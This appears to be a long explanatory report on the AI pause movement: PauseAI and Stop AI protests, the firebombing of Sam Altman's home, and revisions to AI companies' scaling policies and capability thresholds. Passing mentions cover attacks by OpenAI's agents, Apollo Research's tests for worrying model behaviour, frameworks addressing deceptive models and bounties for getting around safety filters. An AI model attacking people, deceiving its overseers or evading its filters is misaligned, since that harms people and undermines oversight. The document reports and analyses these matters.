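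Elmore thinks her critics misunderstand how advocacy works. In her 2025 appeal to effective altruists, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she described advocacy as "a strategy that works at all doses", because public concern helps many safety measures short of a pause. Leicht's critic similarly expects a compromise to include controls built into AI chips, which would be useful even without a pause.

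Leicht may be wrong to look for the moderate wing among senators. Governance groups are a more obvious candidate, and at least one has already taken a moderate position. The Alliance for Secure AI responded to Sanders and Casar's later bill with praise and a request for something more measured. Leicht says nobody is making this kind of move, though one statement is still far from a law.

Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a closely supervised market for outside audits, and finally use what the auditors learn to choose narrow rules. His critic asks what should happen if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous. Leicht doesn't answer this in his reply, which he said was selective, and it is the biggest gap in his plan. If the government should then stop development, it will need the legal power to do so, and somebody will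 have to build support for that power before the auditors report their findings.

### Keeping a movement on message

About six months before the London march, Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argued against building any popular movement for AI safety. He argued that useful policies change with the technology, but people who join a movement for one demand may feel betrayed when its leaders switch to another. His examples of demands that would already be unworkable are a pause at GPT-4's level and a limit of about 10^25 operations on training. PauseAI's proposal, published the year before, contains versions of both. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see whether extinction risk has fallen. One reader pointed out that the Brexit movement had found new goals and kept much of its support, but admitted that this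 rarely produces good policy.

Leicht also feared accusations of astroturfing, which means making a campaign look more spontaneous than it is. He thought 99 senators had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed public opposition was genuine. If funders had been building a movement beforehand, he argued, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition. Leicht called the push for a movement "serious, well-funded", which is a strange description of PauseAI, given its tiny budget. The podcaster John Sherman told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht said he objected only to building public engagement strategically.

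He is right that a movement can drift. A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join the branch are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. It tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data center and researchers who study superintelligence.

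A related worry on LessWrong is that more skillful political actors will take over the support that campaigners create. The example given is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railroads but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies could likewise accept a treaty and obtain an exemption for their own "safety research" while the treaty stops everyone else. PauseAI answers that it has a clear demand, makes members sign a code of conduct and can stop a branch that drifts from using its name. These rules may keep its branches in line, but they don't bind the legislators and lobbyists who would write the exemption.

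### Losing sympathetic insiders

In her appeal for donations, Elmore told effective altruists that they had "lost the plot" and that working at an AI lab was evil. One reader warned that she was driving away undecided people. Elmore accused the reader of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made them uncomfortable. Another commenter then explained that the reader had worked with a member of Elmore's team on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress.

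Others liked her tone, and one thought it attracted people who shared effective altruism's concerns but were tired of its professional manners. The forum's votes fit both reactions. A post in which Elmore told readers they were deluded and should wake up had a net score of 3 from 60 votes, while two of her comments about the movement's closeness to AI companies scored 51 and 39. Users seem to have accepted harsh criticism of the movement more readily than insults aimed at themselves, though a few forum scores are weak evidence about people elsewhere.

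Elmore's posts about individuals have more clearly cost her support. The advocate who refused to fund either PauseAI group while she remained said that she had attacked them for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had compared them to a supporter of slavery. The advocate also said that she had attacked staff at Americans for Responsible Innovation, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who wants AI development stopped, had publicly opposed her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic. An employee of PauseAI US defended telling people that it is wrong to join a company they think may destroy humanity. That moral position is defensible, but it doesn't answer a complaint about how Elmore treats people who work on AI policy.

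Elmore sees her critics' politeness as part of the problem. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025, she described "a serious courage problem" among effective altruists who feared losing legitimacy if they opposed AI companies. A former OpenAI employee agreed, saying that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. A technical researcher who sometimes works with the companies added that policy professionals seemed terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. A campaign that treats all insiders as enemies loses useful witnesses, because insiders like these two could tell the public a great deal about the companies.

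### Quiet work and uninformed legislators

Luke Muehlhauser defends working quietly by pointing to its results, which he says include government institutes, export controls, company safety policies, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and some technical research. He thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people. But he also thinks that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". Since 2010, his own view, before he gives weight to other people's, has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to today's, probably everyone will die or be severely disempowered.

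His list is weaker evidence than it looks. Quiet work had years of funding before pause campaigns existed, so its longer record partly reflects what donors paid for. Many pause advocates wouldn't count company safety policies as progress. And evidence of danger has become stronger since he wrote, most obviously with the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

Elmore complained that effective altruists skipped her protests and then cited the small turnout against her. This raises the same problem of judging a strategy that few people have supported. More early support would have mattered most if big protests grow out of small ones. One skeptic, who had joined protests in Germany over internet freedom and government spending, remembered them as large from the beginning and thought that a movement that has not grown for many months probably won't. Another participant replied that mass protests against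 a German train station had depended on a long history of environmental protest in the region, so those earlier protests may have done the early work.

PauseAI's best anecdote is about Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position but wanted more public support. PauseAI compares politicians in her position to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who picks a crowded, unremarkable place over an empty one that may be wonderful because nobody will blame them for following the crowd if the meal is bad. By this reasoning, concerned voters make PauseAI's position safer for politicians to support. One of its Australian volunteers also heard from a politician's staffer, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. These accounts are plausible, but asking for more public support can also be a polite way to say no. Fournes of PauseAI has conceded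 that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure.

Alfour thinks the trouble starts earlier, because most lawmakers have never heard the argument. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, from February 2026, divides lobbying into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. It describes persuasion as the easiest step, because lawmakers don't want to die either. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, also from 2026, independently supports Alfour's view, reporting from first-hand experience that senior policymakers typically come to meetings unaware that serious people see a big problem. If that is typical, governance groups that avoid the word "extinction" are protecting their reputation with people who have not formed an opinion. Alfour also thinks it is dishonest for people who fear extinction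 to hide that fear from the officials they advise.

As further evidence, Alfour cites two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The commenter who had questioned his count of supporters replied that the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. Another reader thought that information might be enough to get a signature, but that lawmakers would have to accept the underlying worldview before they passed a law that costs an industry a lot of money. Alfour answered that ControlAI wants a series of public commitments, each harder than the one before. Votes on binding laws would test his theory much better than signatures do.

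The commenter did find one member of the House of Commons, Ben Lake, who had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. Lake talked at length about experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for worrying behavior. The work of an evaluator therefore helped a lawmaker discuss these dangers, although Alfour's essay treats working for such evaluators as a way to avoid telling lawmakers about extinction.

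## How have disruptive protest and violence affected the dispute?

Holly Elmore says she expelled the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Outsiders still confuse the two groups. After a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters asked Elmore about him, and some critics blamed the whole movement that warns of extinction from AI.

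### Stop AI's blockades

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. They wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore says in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The halt PauseAI wants could end once developers know how to build safe systems, while Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence, as the San Francisco radio station KALW (2025) reported.

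OpenAI was the first target. Stop AI listed a road blockade on 12 September 2024 and blockades of an office entrance on 24 September and 21 October in a notice for a trial set for January 2025. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to plead necessity, a defense that excuses illegal conduct if it prevented a greater harm. They said OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

In February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and police arrested three people. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher who took part, hoped to use a necessity defense. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer had subpoenaed Altman to testify but a court had quashed the subpoena. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse,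 according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. She received a two-week jail sentence. Democracy Now!, which interviewed her in jail, described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI.

Necessity is a difficult defense for anyone in this movement because courts generally ask whether the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative. A prosecutor could point to PauseAI, which makes a similar demand through petitions, lawful marches and meetings with legislators.

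Stop AI has also criticized people who share its fears, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped onto the stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer". Shah runs a global health charity and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The protester then insulted the audience, Transformer reports. Elmore also accuses effective altruists of complicity with Anthropic, so people in that audience could easily have mistaken the protester for one of her supporters.

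### The November 2025 alarm at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Stop AI said that day that a senior member had allegedly made statements "renouncing nonviolence" and assaulted another member, who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Public information about his words and actions comes from the callers and his former colleagues, not from a court.

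PauseAI US responded that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organized a protest with the same man in 2024. Both statements can be true if the protest came before the split, but someone who knew only about the protest would think the groups were close.

Stop AI handled the November alarm over Kirchner, one of its founders, better than its critics might have expected. It reported him when it could have kept quiet to protect its reputation. It later said that it had removed both founders during 2025. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism who had supported Stop AI, also denounced Kirchner's alleged actions. Earlier that year, Torres had warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about using force, and had mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing.

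### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Police then arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say it called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted to trying to kill Altman.

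Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in the state case. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

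His documented links to the campaigns are all online. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote that midnight was close and that it was "time to actually act". The Decoder reports that a moderator responded by threatening to ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI said he had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which was standard for a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realized investigators might need them.

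Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups have reason to play down their connection with him, but PauseAI volunteered the awkward detail about the deleted messages.

Other claims go further than this evidence. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called the suspect a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. Anyone can join PauseAI's Discord server, so "member" suggests far more involvement than posting there requires. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout. The call alone is very weak evidence of a conspiracy. Police arrested two other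 people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing, but the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

PauseAI condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that AI safety insiders were generally quick to condemn it, while many people outside the field were delighted. Some joked about the quality of the Molotov cocktail, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Much of the delight seems to have come from anger at technology billionaires rather than fear of extinction.

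### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, holds the campaigners partly responsible. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that repeated claims of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warned that some people can become more extreme when their concerns are ignored.

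Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible for a suspect who had written about the risk of extinction, but if he was psychotic, it is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered. Campaigners are also not the only people who spread the idea, since Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Campaigners can't reasonably withhold a warning they believe is true just because one reader might act on it violently, but they can avoid combining it with talk of arson.

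The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him in 2025, when clips from his podcast surfaced. In the clips, according to Transformer, he called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public, once it learned of the danger, would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

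He may well have meant that, but a listener would have needed his later explanation to know it. The center had hired him to reach people outside the field, and his bluntness was presumably part of the appeal. A governance group that hires a campaigner also has to answer for the campaigner's earlier statements. The center could end the connection by ending his employment, but critics may still call someone a PauseAI member after the group has banned him from its server.

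### Hunger strikes and the argument from urgency

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to hold his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company stopped, and Trazzi later organized Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026. The marchers asked company heads to commit to pausing if everyone else does, a milder demand than Reichstadter's.

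Police arrested demonstrators outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A second hunger strike began there on 23 November. The striker, Elliot Callender, wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*).

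TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that the striker listed eight conditions and would stop if any one of them were met. The easiest for Anthropic would be to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Anthropic had already told investors about this danger in its prospectus. Four of the conditions would let him stop without a concession from anyone, for example if his health fell below limits he had set or he found a better use for his time. These make the strike safer but put less pressure on Anthropic. He was still fasting on 2 December.

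A hunger strike is legal and endangers only the striker, so it does not settle whether campaigners should break the law. On that question, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Advocates could believe their own warnings and still reject such measures, because even someone who is certain of catastrophe has no reason to choose a tactic that won't prevent it. Blocking a door for a few hours barely delays an AI company, so a blockade has to work mainly by changing other people's minds.

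Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm" through civil disobedience. The political theorist Markus Holdo argues for disruptive protest in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026) and reports that many people think Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing. Max Tegmark of FLI called her trial farcical because she went to jail while the executives who say their products may cause human extinction did not. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Chained doors can be dangerous in an emergency, but none of Kaufmyn's convictions was for hurting anyone.

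Elmore prefers "democratic change through democratic means". This suits her group, which needs legislators to pass a law and governments to sign a treaty, because many officials will avoid people who have just been arrested. Stop AI addresses the companies and the public more directly, so for it the publicity may be worth an arrest. Neither group has shown that its approach changes more minds than the other's.

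No belief, however urgent, justifies murder or arson. Transformer suggests that a radicalized person might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil if it saved humanity. It would not save humanity, because OpenAI would continue under someone else, as would its competitors, and a treaty would be harder to negotiate if the public associated it with terrorism.

### Who bears the cost of the confusion?

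Altman's family and the employees who sheltered in their offices were the people directly in danger. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

PauseAI has the most to lose of the campaigns when outsiders confuse the groups. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions about Moreno-Gama began. She told Goldman she was "being really smeared with a connection to this event". Stop AI's members also worried about the association, though their group depends less on access to officials.

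PauseAI and Stop AI have not always made themselves easy to tell apart. Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, about three weeks before the attack, and Stop AI also took part. This doesn't contradict PauseAI's statement that the two groups don't work together, since anyone can join a public protest, but a passerby would have seen them on the same side.

The attack may also harm governance groups, because Tan's criticism was not limited to PauseAI. He called the attack the predictable result of an ideology "backed by billions". PauseAI has had very little money, so the description fits the wider field of AI safety much better. There is little evidence so far that any governance group lost a meeting or a grant over the attack. Still, Tan's remark shows a limit of the radical flank effect, since Stop AI can make PauseAI look moderate, and PauseAI can make a think tank look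 moderate, only to people who know that these are different organizations.

In its statement on the attack, PauseAI argued that violence becomes more likely without a peaceful, lawful movement, because desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to "give people something other than violence to do". Transformer compares AI safety with the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades with less violence than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement could drift away from extinction risk and damage experts' credibility, but that is a different risk and doesn't refute PauseAI's argument about violence.

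The available cases only partly support PauseAI. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act, but he took up neither. Kirchner had helped found one of those groups. But nobody can count the angry people who joined a march and never considered violence again, and marches of a few hundred people are too small to reach most people who might consider violence. Stop AI says that in November 2025 a member stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons and the group alerted the police. This is the best evidence for organizing, because a man acting alone would have had no colleagues to do either.

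## Were company safety policies an alternative to a pause or a way to avoid one?

Supporters of company safety policies presented them as a practical form of pause, while critics thought they sounded stricter than they were and would help the companies avoid regulation. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more dangerous models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. A few weeks later, in March, marchers asked AI companies to pause if everyone else did, a weaker commitment than the one Anthropic had withdrawn.

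### How a scaling policy works

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who was still at Open Philanthropy. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* describes a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. The developer chooses capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, tests its models for them, and lists the safeguards it would need at each one. If a model is about to cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses until they are. A company that prepares early enough never has to pause, so the absence of a pause doesn't by itself show that a policy has failed.

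Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

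Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 against both thresholds before releasing it in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as having crossed only the lower one. The results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore released it with the biological safeguards it already used on similar models. At the lower threshold, these include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. If Opus 5.5 had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic planned to apply safeguards at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the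 most worrying routes to a new weapon.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

A company can also have the right safeguard and fail to switch it on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers had been off for 11 months in chats with contractors. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, in a type of report that its 2026 policy had introduced, and lowered its February verdict. But outsiders could not have discovered the problem during those 11 months.

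### The exchange of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped draft its first scaling policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger welcomed pause advocacy because it built public support for regulation, but thought it "seems to lack any sort of coherent policy position", whereas a scaling policy at least specified what would start and end a pause. Hubinger told commenters that such policies were not sufficient, and agreed that a moratorium, a global cap on computing power or a licensing regime would also be good. Hubinger disagreed with pause advocates about what to ask for first.

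Simeon Campos, who runs SaferAI, replied later that month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management, gave a misleadingly rosy picture, and allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver. In most dangerous industries, a risk manager sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm, then shows that the actual risk is below it. The AI companies had named dangerous capabilities without saying how much risk they would accept. Campos thought that if a company couldn't rule out a 1% chance of extinction, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name. Among other changes, he proposed starting from existing risk management methods and renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

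One of Hubinger's commenters worried that supporters were defending an ideal policy, with named tests and a fixed response to each result, while the policies companies had published were much vaguer. The commenter feared that legislators might not notice the difference. Another participant thought Anthropic came closest to the ideal because it had promised not to reach its fourth safety level before publishing the rules for it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance.

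Connor Leahy and ControlAI made the harsher accusation that the companies were promoting responsible scaling to head off regulation. They campaigned against responsible scaling as governments prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. In their view, a voluntary promise gave ministers something to praise at the summit and left the companies free to continue.

The people who developed the idea answered that a conditional commitment is easier to win than an immediate halt. An executive who thinks the danger is remote gives up little by promising to stop if it arrives, and someone who thinks it is close gets a promise that should soon take effect. Governments can then copy the parts that work into law. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that good policies would make a pause more likely but were no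 substitute for regulation. He thought good policies could make AI development about ten times safer, assuming that governments coordinated internationally to regulate it.

Karnofsky went further in *We're not ready* (2023). His ideal was a worldwide pause on more capable general models, on the chips most useful for training them and on the relevant research. He thought the pause should plausibly last decades, including short periods of progress between pauses. It is hard to believe that he supported scaling policies in order to prevent regulation. The companies may still have found the policies useful for that purpose, and nobody has published evidence that settles what their executives intended.

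The evaluators' argument has a weakness that does not depend on motive. If a promise is easy to obtain because it won't constrain the company until far in the future, the company has the strongest reason to withdraw it when it starts to do so, and nobody outside the company could enforce these promises.

### What the companies changed

The table lists the main revisions to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (first published in December 2023), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (first published in May 2024).

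| Company and date | Main changes | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Extended the interval between full tests from three months to six; replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; added a threshold for AI research | Mostly loosened |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each threshold and addressed deceptive models; said its own adoption might depend on other developers | Tightened in scope, loosened in force |
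| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for state programs; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Tightened and loosened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Clarified its criteria; stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones | Loosened, partly clearer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
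| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some large internal uses | Tightened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to stop regardless of competitors; introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports | Loosened on stopping, tightened on reporting |
| Anthropic, early April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more precisely; stated that it could still choose to pause | Clearer |
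| Anthropic, late April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new weapons | Changed, with no clear direction |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; gave fewer employees the full risk report; required itself to disclose redactions | Mostly loosened |

Some of the early loosening followed lapses. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to confirm that a model was short of a threshold by the sixfold margin mentioned in its policy. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then doubled the interval between tests and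 replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because, it said, rushing made tests worse and nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. Both points are sensible, but a regulator would probably not let a company choose its own remedy for missing a requirement.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy mattered far more. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

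This is the usual objection to one company pausing alone, and it applied just as well in 2023. Hubinger's proposal had always relied on a company being willing to stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic also gave up the promise just as the promise was becoming more likely to matter. Two weeks earlier, it had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and more subjective.

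Anthropic plans some safeguards whatever its competitors do, and version 3.4 of its safety policy requires it to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is alone in approaching a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it must wait until it has matched or exceeded their precautions. The Next Web therefore oversimplified when it reported that Anthropic would now only match its competitors' safety efforts. But Anthropic has no obligation to stop in a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation pause advocates fear most.

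*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance-focused research institute GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow. GovAI valued the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made allowances for less careful rivals in 2025. GovAI's point about honesty is fair, but it also supports Campos, who warned in 2023 that the companies were promising more than they would deliver.

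Pause advocates took Anthropic's February rewrite as proof that company safety policies were a way to avoid a pause. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 declaration whose signatories include Max Tegmark of FLI and Nate Soares of MIRI, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The pledge to stop did become weaker, but "quietly" is harder to defend, since Anthropic announced the rewrite, explained it publicly and keeps a log of every version.

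### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Later in 2026, the threshold for automated AI research tested what remained of the policy. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and progress must look likely to accelerate further.

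Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together give a ninefold improvement. Two such years would give 9 × 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year.

This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, which is how some readers had understood the February text. Cotra (2026) estimated the difference in the post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also comes from growth in computing power, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research work must rise by the square of the desired speedup, or about four to nine times. New ideas also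 get harder to find, so Cotra guessed that the current figure might be ten. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated twelve. If doubling researchers' productivity had been enough, the company would probably have crossed its threshold well before November. The April change was therefore important, even though Anthropic described it as a clarification.

In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly increased progress but other factors kept the overall pace steady or slowing. A month later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*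 (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the study, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Outsiders can't properly check the decision because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential. Anthropic also redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in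 October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's plan for a dramatic acceleration of AI development includes ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic also aims to find more ways around its own filters than the outsiders in its bounty programs do. These measures could reduce the danger considerably, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop. Version 2.2 of its policy also treated this acceleration as a threshold, and Anthropic would have had to delay if it lacked adequate safeguards, though it might have had them ready in time. The rewritten policy no longer made adequate safeguards a condition of continuing.

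### Has any company stopped?

No company has announced that it stopped training a model because the model had crossed a threshold, but the policies have affected how companies release models. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower weapons threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that one of his original goals was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The 2025 release is good evidence that a threshold can do this, at least when the safeguards are affordable and don't delay a release for long.

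Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 vetted partners in April 2026, after the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so the company made this decision separately. In June, it released a version with filters against dangerous requests.

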